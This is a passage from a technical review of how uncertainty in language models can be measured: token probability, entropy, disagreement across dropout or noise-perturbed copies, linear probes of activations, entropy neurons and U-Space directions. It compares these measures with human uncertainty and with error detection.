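| Copies' average entropy, summed | 81.0% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| Token log-probability, summed | 80.0% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| Token log-probability, averaged | 72.2% | 55.4% | 52.8% |

The paper's main comparison uses the averaged log-probability from the last row, which makes TokUR look far better than token probability. Most of that advantage disappears when an appendix uses the summed log-probability instead. Disagreement beats summed log-probability by 1.5 points on competition problems but does worse on school arithmetic.

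The choice between adding and averaging matters because wrong solutions tend to be longer. If every token contributes 0.1 to the score, a 200-token solution totals 20 and a 400-token solution totals 40, but both average 0.1. Adding therefore tends to give longer solutions higher scores, which helps identify wrong ones. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, length alone had an AUROC of 76% on competition problems, compared with 80% for disagreement.

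Disagreement did better than log-probability at choosing between several answers to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had each model write 16 answers, kept the one or two with the best scores and took the final answer from those. This time they averaged the scores over length, so longer answers were not automatically penalized. Choosing by disagreement gave Llama 3.2 1B an accuracy of 50.4% on school arithmetic, compared with 47.1% when choosing by log-probability. On competition problems, the figures were 28.3% and 26.4%. The advantage on school arithmetic shrank to about one percentage point when there were 256 answers to choose from. Of these tests, this one gives the best evidence that variation between copies contains useful information beyond token probability.

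Yet disagreement failed as a filter for long factual answers, where missing knowledge should matter most. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 3B write such answers and measured the share of claims that were true. The share was 52.4% over all the answers. Keeping only the half with the lowest disagreement lowered it to 45.3%, and filtering by log-probability lowered it to 45.0%. Filtering by the copies' average entropy raised it to 61.5%.

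The estimates of disagreement were also rough because the standard setting used only two samples per token. A long solution partly makes up for this with its hundreds of tokens, but the one-word answers in a typicality experiment would need many more samples. With too little noise, disagreement added no information beyond log-probability. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.2, uncertainty rose sharply and the scores became less useful.

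### Random shifts in normalization layers

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, made a population by changing a different part of the network. Transformers rescale their activations at many points with normalization layers. Their method, B-Trans, adds a random shift to the output of each of these layers:

output = normalized activations + z

It draws a new z from a normal distribution at the start of each response and keeps it fixed until the end, so a single altered model generates the whole response and a different one generates the next.

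Qwen3 1.7B solved 46.4% of the competition mathematics problems when the shift stayed fixed throughout each answer, compared with 40.2% when the researchers drew a new shift for every token. But TokUR worked better with new noise at each token. The findings are compatible because TokUR's altered copies only score text that the intact model has written, whereas a B-Trans model builds on its own earlier steps.

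Yang and Zhang compared B-Trans with ordinary random sampling at a high temperature. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, the two methods were about equally accurate when each gave one answer per question. With up to 16 answers, B-Trans was more likely to produce at least one correct answer. Its answers to open-ended questions also differed more in meaning. In a separate experiment, they used the varied answers to train Qwen3 1.7B, which raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 51.5% to 55.7%.

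These results show that the altered models are varied and still competent, but don't test a measure of uncertainty. If 15 of 16 models give the same wrong answer and the other is right, the question counts as a success, although a user who trusted the majority would be misled. Yang and Zhang didn't check whether the models disagreed more on questions they got wrong, and didn't compare that disagreement with token probability.

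B-Trans could still be useful for psychology experiments. Roberts and colleagues needed each copy of the model to stay the same from one prompt to the next. Yang and Zhang estimate that storing fixed dropout masks for one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model could take about 14 gigabytes, compared with less than a megabyte for B-Trans's shifts. Researchers could save 50 sets of shifts and give the same 50 models every item in a typicality or fan experiment. Yang and Zhang set the size of the shifts by hand.

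### Disagreement as a warning about a teacher model

Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which can pass on the teacher's mistakes. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) used dropout to decide when the student should not learn from the teacher. They measured disagreement between dropout copies of each model, using the same mutual information as in the entropy split. They skipped a training step when disagreement was unusually high for the teacher but not for the student.

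If disagreement signals missing knowledge, a teacher should be less accurate on the text that this rule rejects. Sengupta and colleagues had another language model grade the factual accuracy of answers from the teacher OpenLLaMA 7B on a scale from 0 to 100. Rejected answers averaged 25.2 and the rest 28.6. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and a second test gave weaker evidence (p = 0.26), so they don't claim that the rule picks out false answers.

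The rule improved the students' average scores on a measure of overlap with reference answers by 0.46 to 2.90 points when used with the researchers' own training method. With one standard method, it lowered all five students' average scores, by up to 3.91 points. Skipping part of the training could itself affect the scores, and the best results came from skipping roughly 50% to 70% of it. A comparison with random skipping at the same rate would show how much of the benefit came from disagreement.

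### A model that hesitates over an odd sentence

Bhandari, Lopopolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension* that random weights made a network's uncertainty more like a person's. They looked at sentences such as "During dinner, the pizza eats the woman", where the pizza is grammatically the eater but common sense suggests the woman is. People find such conflicts hard. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira, about a quarter of students took "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man.

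The researchers used a small network that reads a sentence and then answers questions about who did what. They trained it on 10,000 artificial sentences in which people ate food and never the reverse. Given the odd sentence, the ordinary network confidently treated the woman as the eater and the pizza as the food. For the Bayesian version, the researchers kept most of the network fixed and replaced the weights of its last layer with a set of plausible alternatives, then averaged the predictions. (Their fitting method includes a step called dropout, but it doesn't switch off units when the network makes a prediction.)

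The Bayesian version gave the common-sense reading a lower probability and the grammatical reading a higher one. The probability of an irrelevant eater such as "chess" also went down, so the Bayesian version wasn't raising the probability of unlikely answers indiscriminately. The result held across eight sentence pairs and ten separately trained networks.

This supports the idea that uncertainty about weights can produce human-like doubt, but the doubt appeared in the average probability. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test whether the variance across sets of weights was higher for the odd sentences. They also didn't compare the network with new human data, so "more human-like" means only that its predictions became less confident where people are known to struggle.

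Variance could still have contributed to this doubt because, as shown earlier, a wide spread in log-odds raises the average probability of an unlikely outcome. Roberts and colleagues' fan experiments used the median, which a wider spread doesn't raise in this way. They could use the same 50 copies to check whether the mean tracked the human effect better than the median or the intact model's probability did.

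### Coins, dice and playing cards

Prompts about chance offer a direct test of token probability, because the correct probabilities are known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten such prompts, including "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and told them to reply only with the result. In a second version, they added wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They ran each version five times and recorded the average probability of the model's answer. Five of the prompts gave these results:

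| Prompt | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, told to be fair or random | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, told to be fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.872 | 0.7 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.028 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

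Both models answered "heads" to every coin prompt and "4" to every die prompt. Asking for a fair or random choice usually brought GPT-4.1 somewhat closer to the correct probability, but it moved DeepSeek further away on four of the ten prompts. Asking DeepSeek to pick a card at random raised the probability of its answer, usually the seven of hearts, to nearly 1.

The first version of the prompts is a weak test because "Pick a Shakespeare play" doesn't require every play to be equally likely. The second version is fairer, and even there, every answer from both models was a possible outcome. High confidence that "4" is an acceptable reply was therefore correct, and the probability of 0.924 is wrong only if we read it as the chance of rolling a four.

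The DeepSeek figures are also a reason for caution about the probabilities that companies report. If the model had given "4" with the reported average probabilities, 0.3 in five runs and 0.593 in the other five, the chance of ten fours in a row would have been well below one in a thousand. The service may have chosen its answers from a sharper distribution than the one it reported. Companies also reveal only the most probable tokens, 20 in this case, so Toney-Wails and Wails could only approximate the entropy for prompts with many possible answers.

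Variance across a population of copies wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. If the copies give "heads" an average probability of 0.999, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.032, by the ceiling on variance described earlier. The copies would look almost unanimous even though their average was far from 0.5. Toney-Wails and Wails tested only single models, through the companies' online services.

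### Three reasons for an even spread

Coin tosses make a model look too certain. But as the earlier example of the digits of π showed, a model that knows the answer can also look uncertain if it has many good replies to choose from. If N replies are equally good and the model gives each of them a probability of 1/N, its entropy is

−N × (1/N) × ln(1/N) = ln N

Zhang and colleagues mention the request "Name a city in the UK", which has many correct answers no matter how much training data the model has. If the model assigns equal probability to 50 cities, the entropy is 3.91 nats. The entropy would be the same if the model were asked for an obscure poet's birthplace and assigned equal probability to the same 50 cities, although only one would be correct.

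A third case is an ambiguous question, such as "How far is Portland from Boston?", where Portland could be the city in Maine or the one in Oregon. A model that knows both distances might give each a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69.

Changing the prompt can separate the three sources of uncertainty. Specifying which Portland should remove the uncertainty in the last example, and adding a short biography of the poet should remove it in the second. Neither a clearer question nor more information should remove it in the first, because the UK has many cities. Researchers could therefore measure the entropy before and after each change, using questions where they already know the source of the uncertainty.

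In principle, disagreement between copies should handle the request for a UK city better than entropy does, because copies that all know the cities would agree. In practice, random changes to the network also shift the probabilities of good answers. If these changes move each logit independently, with a standard deviation of s, the earlier approximation for mutual information becomes

mutual information ≈ ½ × s² × (1 − sum of the squared probabilities)

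With s = 0.4, this is 0.078 for 50 equally likely cities and 0.008 for a question where the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. The copies would appear to lack about ten times as much knowledge about the cities as about the other question, even though the noise is the same for both and the model knows the cities perfectly well. Using a dropout population can therefore also make a wide choice look like ignorance, unless researchers correct for the noise.

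### Why calibration on text isn't enough

A model can predict text accurately and still give poor probabilities for events. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is the loss mentioned earlier. Entropy is the average surprise under the model's own probabilities. In the opening example, the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for "bird", "small" and "tree" give surprises of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, and an entropy of 0.83. If the three words followed in those proportions, the average surprise in the text would also be 0.83. If they followed 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, it would be 1.21, which is higher than the entropy because the model was too confident.

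A close match between expected and actual surprise over a large body of text is good but limited evidence that a model is well calibrated, because overconfidence on some tokens can cancel out underconfidence on others. Many tokens are also easy to predict from spelling and grammar, so an average over all tokens is a poor measure of calibration on the few that express a judgement about the world.

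Even perfect predictions of text would only reflect what people write, which can differ from how often events happen. People report plane crashes far more often than uneventful flights, so a model that matched news reports exactly would greatly overstate how common crashes are. If stories about coin tosses mention heads more often than tails, a calibrated model should favour "heads" when it continues such a story, even though a fair coin lands on each side equally often. Models such as GPT-4.1 have also had further training to give helpful replies, after which their probabilities need not match word frequencies in any body of text.

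Another problem is that a model can split an event's probability among different wordings. Suppose a model completing a weather forecast gives "rain" a probability of 0.35, "sunny" 0.25, "clear" 0.25 and "dry" 0.15. "Rain" is the most probable word, but the model gives dry weather a total probability of 0.65. To get the probability of an event, we have to add up the probabilities of every way of describing it, which is hard for open-ended answers.

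Asking the model to state the odds avoids some of these difficulties, but token probability then applies to the stated odds instead of the outcome. For example, a model might reply that a fair coin has a "50%" chance of landing heads and give that reply a probability of 0.99.

Toney-Wails and Wails cite an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues in which the prompt gave the odds. In one problem, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag with 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, so "red" should have a probability of about 0.15. The models' token probabilities didn't match the odds and changed with the wording of the prompt.

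The table sets out what these tests and calculations suggest each measure can detect:

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token | Weak support for an answer, which often accompanies mistakes in mathematics | Why support is weak, and the odds of the event that the answer describes |
| Entropy | How widely a model spreads its probability | Whether the cause is missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or several good answers |
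| Variance across a dropout population | Predictions that change when units are missing | Gaps in the data, at least in small regression problems, and mistakes that all the copies share |
| Disagreement after adding noise to attention weights | Many wrong solutions in mathematics, and sometimes the better of several answers | False claims in long factual answers |
| Disagreement between separately trained networks | Gaps in the data, in the same regression problems | Mistakes that every training run repeats |

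## Evidence from inside the models

Every measure so far comes from output probabilities, whether from one model or a population of copies. Earlier layers could hold information about human uncertainty that these probabilities don't show. In a 2026 study of 30 decoder-only models, Moore and colleagues could usually predict how much people disagreed about a question better from a model's internal activations than from its output. It is less clear whether this information amounts to uncertainty, and whether the models use it.

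### Linear probes

After each layer of a transformer, the network's current state for a token is a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe is a regression that predicts an outside quantity, such as human disagreement, from that list:

prediction = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

The a's are the activations. The researcher finds the values of b and the w's that minimize the squared error on a set of training items, without changing the language model. The researcher must then test the probe on new items, because a regression with more activations than training items can usually fit the training items perfectly, even if the target is random numbers.

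Moore and colleagues gave each model the 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. At every layer, they fitted separate regressions that used these activations to predict the entropy of people's answers, the average response time, and the average response time for correct answers. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the questions into ten groups and predicts each group with a regression fitted to the other nine.

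The entropy of people's answers was the easiest of the three to predict in nearly every model. Predictions of it tended to correlate more strongly with the actual values at greater depth, while the correlation for response time stayed fairly flat. In Gemma 2 9B, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy, compared with 0.32 for the best output measure. Moore and colleagues call this an extreme example. They suggest that models may resemble groups of people more than representative individuals.

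That suggestion depends on how precisely the human data measure each quantity. If average response times from two similar groups of participants correlated at only 0.5, even a perfect predictor of the underlying times would correlate at only about 0.71 with either group's averages. If the groups' entropies correlated at 0.9, the limit would be about 0.95. Response time could therefore look harder to predict just because its measurements are noisier.

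The study didn't compare the probes with population variance.

### The advantage of fitting

A regression with thousands of weights fitted to human answers has an advantage over output entropy, which has no fitted weights. A fairer comparison would fit a second regression to all the output measures, using the same ten groups of questions. In the Pew study, a regression of this kind predicted human entropy on new questions with a correlation of about 0.5, so the second regression might close much of the gap. The two figures for Gemma also use different statistics, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 for the probe and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.32 for the output.

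The 0.6 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 421 questions, a useless predictor would typically have a correlation within about 0.05 of zero, and choosing the best of several dozen layers wouldn't raise this anywhere near 0.6. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced training a probe on randomly assigned labels to check how much it can achieve by itself. Here, researchers could shuffle the human entropies among the questions and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. A result near zero would rule out some errors in the method, but it wouldn't show what the original probe had learned.

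### Difficulty and topic

The probe may have learned which questions people find hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, studied about 4,000 problems from school mathematics competitions, with difficulty scores based on students' results. They fitted regressions to the activations of several models, and also to the words in each problem and to its length. The table shows the range of correlations across models:

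| Quantity predicted | From activations | From words | From length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.15 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–0.47 | 0.19–0.30 |

The wording of the questions alone provided most of the activations' power to predict how difficult students would find them. The activations also predicted students' difficulty better than they predicted the model's own success. A model's activations could contain information about human difficulty without the model being uncertain, just as a teacher who is sure of an answer can know that pupils will struggle with the question.

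Difficulty and disagreement are closely related in the general-knowledge data, but equally difficult questions can produce different amounts of disagreement. Suppose 40% of people choose the right answer to a four-option question. If the other 60% split evenly between the three wrong answers, the entropy is 0.96 on the scale from 0 to 1. If they all choose the same wrong answer, it is 0.49. A probe that had learned only difficulty would make the same prediction in both cases. Researchers could therefore test whether the probe still predicts entropy among questions that similar shares of people get right.

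Comparing the probe with a regression on only the words of the 421 questions would show how much the activations add. Researchers should also hold out whole topics from training. Otherwise a probe could predict that a question about the Beatles is likely to divide people because another Beatles question did, without any information about how hard the new question is.

Reporting the probe's errors separately for easy and hard questions would help. In *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict facts such as the year a historical figure died. The probes were less accurate for groups of items on which the model's repeated answers varied more. If the same is true of probes for human disagreement, they may work worst on the questions where a measure of uncertainty is most needed.

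### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a probe that predicts human disagreement may rely on information that has no effect on the model's answers. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that later layers may never use a property that a probe can detect.

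Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed how ordinary regression can contribute to this problem. If we rewrite the activations as a set of uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance of the direction + penalty ÷ number of items)

Ordinary regression gives a weight of 0.25 to a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. It gives 0.50, twice the weight, to a nearly constant direction with a variance of 0.01 and a chance covariance of 0.005, even though the first direction is the informative one. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. If the penalty divided by the number of items is 0.1, the weight of the informative direction becomes 0.24 and that of the nearly constant one becomes 0.05.

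Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with the birth years of famous people. They replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The squared error was 13.7 with the direction from ordinary regression, the same as with no replacement, and 7.1 with a ridge probe whose penalty they had chosen for its performance on this test. In a small transformer, the ordinary probe had almost no effect on the output even though it predicted held-out items very well.

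Moore and colleagues describe their probes as simple linear regressions and don't mention a penalty. With about 379 training questions and thousands of activations, ordinary regression has many solutions that fit equally well, so the direction a probe finds depends partly on which solution the software returns. A ridge penalty would make the choice less arbitrary, but only an intervention could show whether the model uses the direction.

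*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that detects whether a statement is true, using a related model, Gemma 2 9B Instruct. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into components called features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both measures changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%.

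### Changing confidence directly

A study of the model's own confidence suggests how researchers might intervene on human-like uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, and subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding the resulting direction to the activations on other questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

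Confidence still predicted abstention after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for question difficulty and topic, which Moore and colleagues didn't do in their probe results. But Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, the fifth option. The direction they identified may therefore partly represent a preference against that option.

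Researchers could make a similar change along the direction that predicts human disagreement. If the model uses this information as uncertainty, its probabilities should spread more evenly over the four answers. Changes of the same size along random directions would be a control. Repeating the experiment in each member of a dropout population would show whether the change affects the average probability, the variance or both.

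A direction can affect behaviour for reasons other than uncertainty, so the outcome measured needs careful choice. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) pushed a small mathematics model towards the activations typical of easy problems, and it solved more problems. It also wrote shorter answers and more code. In one example, the unaltered model repeated a word fragment until it ran out of space, while the altered version solved the problem. The improvement may therefore have come from less repetition rather than a change in the model's certainty.

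### Changes of mind between layers

Some measures of a model's internal processing don't need a probe trained on activations. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) applied the network's final step to each earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would output if it stopped there. They recorded how strongly these probabilities favoured a tempting wrong answer, and the layer from which they consistently favoured the right one.

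Hu and colleagues tested 18 decoder-only models on tasks that included sorting 19 animals into categories. People had done the same task with a computer mouse, so the data included response times and how far the cursor strayed towards the wrong category. People may be tempted to call a whale a fish, for example. Across the tasks, measures of how the models' probabilities changed between layers often improved predictions of human accuracy and response time, even when those predictions already used the final layer's probabilities and entropy.

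This is better evidence of human-like processing than a probe fitted to thousands of activations, because each measure adds only one number per question. It also suggests that a decoder-only model can give a confident final answer after an internal conflict that the output doesn't show. But the animal task had only six unusual animals, and larger models predicted human behaviour less well on it. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes similar results for reading, where probabilities from intermediate layers have matched some human reading times better than final-layer probabilities.

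### How a model adjusts its confidence

An internal signal may be missing from the output partly because the last layer adjusts the model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines two kinds of neuron that do this.

Entropy neurons work through the final normalization, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation before the network converts them into logits. GPT-2 Small has 768 of these activations, and about a dozen directions among them have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons add activity along these directions, which raises the standard deviation. The normalization then shrinks all the other activations, and the logits shrink by roughly the same factor.

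In the opening example, the logits for "bird", "small" and "tree" were 2, 1 and 0. Halving them gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The probability of "bird" falls from 0.67 to 0.51 and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02, but the ranking of the three words stays the same.

To test whether entropy neurons act through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity, first letting the normalization scale adjust and then holding it constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the model's loss but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several families of decoder-only models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2.

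One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small was especially active when a passage repeated itself. Capping its activity at its earlier average reduced output entropy by up to 70% during the repetition. The neuron normally makes GPT-2 less confident that the repetition will continue, which slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss from confident mistakes. Average effects can be much smaller. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the effect of the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%.

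Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Suppose "small" is four times as common as either "bird" or "tree", and a neuron adds half the logarithm of each word's frequency to its logit. This doubles the probability of "small" relative to the others, so the probability of "bird" falls from 0.67 to 0.53. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons can change the ranking of the words if the adjustment is large enough.

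Less confident predictions tend to be closer to overall word frequencies. But in Pythia 410M, a small model, Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron that lowered confidence by making common words less likely. The model tended to overpredict common words, so reducing their probabilities brought its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

### Confidence without a change in knowledge

These mechanisms could change token probability without a matching change in the information the model has. This is an inference, since Stolfo and colleagues didn't compare the neurons' activity with human uncertainty. Suppose two prompts provide equal support for "bird" over "small", but one contains repeated text that activates an entropy neuron. The probability of "bird" would be lower after that prompt, although the model has the same information about birds. The neuron's activity could also reflect something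 the model has learned, such as how often its predictions fail in repeated text. The lower probability would then reflect how reliable the prediction is.

Rescaling could affect population variance too. Suppose there are two possible answers and the copies differ only in how much the final normalization scales the logits, with a standard deviation of 10%. The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so their spread is 10% of their size:

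| Probability of an answer | Log-odds | Spread in log-odds across copies | Standard deviation of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.29 | 0.014 |

The copies produce the same log-odds when the competing tokens are equally likely, because scaling a difference of zero has no effect. Real dropout also disturbs the logits individually, so it wouldn't produce exactly this pattern. But the calculation shows that the spread in log-odds can vary with token probability for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. Researchers could check how much this matters by holding the final scale constant across the copies.

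Entropy neurons probably don't explain why instruction tuning made the models' uncertainty less human-like. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after such training, and concluded that these neurons couldn't account for the difference in confidence.

### Directions for different kinds of uncertainty

Activations may also help show whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the text could continue in several ways. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a model's activations to predict when a much larger model would be more confident about the next token. If the larger model is confident, the smaller one's uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge. The probes were accurate and also worked on types of text they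 hadn't been trained on.

In October 2026, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, introduced a method that doesn't require a trained probe. It works as follows:

1. Collect words that express uncertainty or certainty, and sort them into four categories: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
2. For each word, use the average effect of a middle layer on the final layer to find the direction in the middle layer's activations that raises the word's logit.
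3. In each category, average the directions for the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words.
4. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are at right angles to one another.

Projecting a token's activations onto these directions shows which kinds of uncertainty the activations most resemble. To score a whole answer, Braun and colleagues calculate an alignment score at the end of the model's written reasoning, then multiply it by the average output entropy over the reasoning. The alignment score depends only on the balance between the four directions, not on the overall strength of the projection. It ranges from about 0.6, when the activations point equally away from all four, to 2.6, when they point equally towards all four.

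They tested whether the scores were higher for wrong answers on four sets of questions covering mathematics, factual knowledge and other subjects. To remove the effect of length, they also compared answers of similar length. The table gives the AUROC for these comparisons, where 50% is chance:

| Measure | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 52.1% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
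| TokUR | 65.1% | 61.3% | 54.2% |
| Average output entropy | 66.1% | 68.9% | 62.6% |
| U-Space alignment | 66.3% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| Alignment × entropy | 68.4% | 71.0% | 68.3% |

The combined score beat output entropy by about 2 percentage points in two models and nearly 6 in the third. In Qwen, alignment did worse than entropy, but combining the two still helped, so the activations probably contain information that entropy doesn't capture. TokUR, which compares copies of a model with noisy attention weights, lost 9.4 points on average when Braun and colleagues controlled for length, so length may explain much of its apparent success.

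Braun and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations and found that this could make a model give hesitant answers even to simple questions. But the directions come from words for concepts such as doubt and ambiguity, so adding them could make the model's language more hesitant without changing its estimate of whether it is right. Checking whether adding them also changes the probabilities of labelled answers, such as A to D, would help to separate a change in language from a change in that estimate.

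The four categories need to be tested separately. Prompts designed to create each kind of uncertainty produced activations associated with words that describe it, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity. A stricter test would revise the earlier questions about Portland and the obscure poet. Clarifying the Portland question should reduce alignment with the ambiguity direction, and adding information to the poet question should reduce alignment with the direction for incomplete information.

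U-Space's main tests concern wrong answers, so they don't show whether its directions match human uncertainty. Researchers could test this by measuring alignment with the directions on the 421 general-knowledge questions and comparing it with the entropy of people's answers. If alignment correlated with human entropy better than the model's output entropy does, the improvement couldn't come from fitting a regression to people's answers, because the directions come from word lists.
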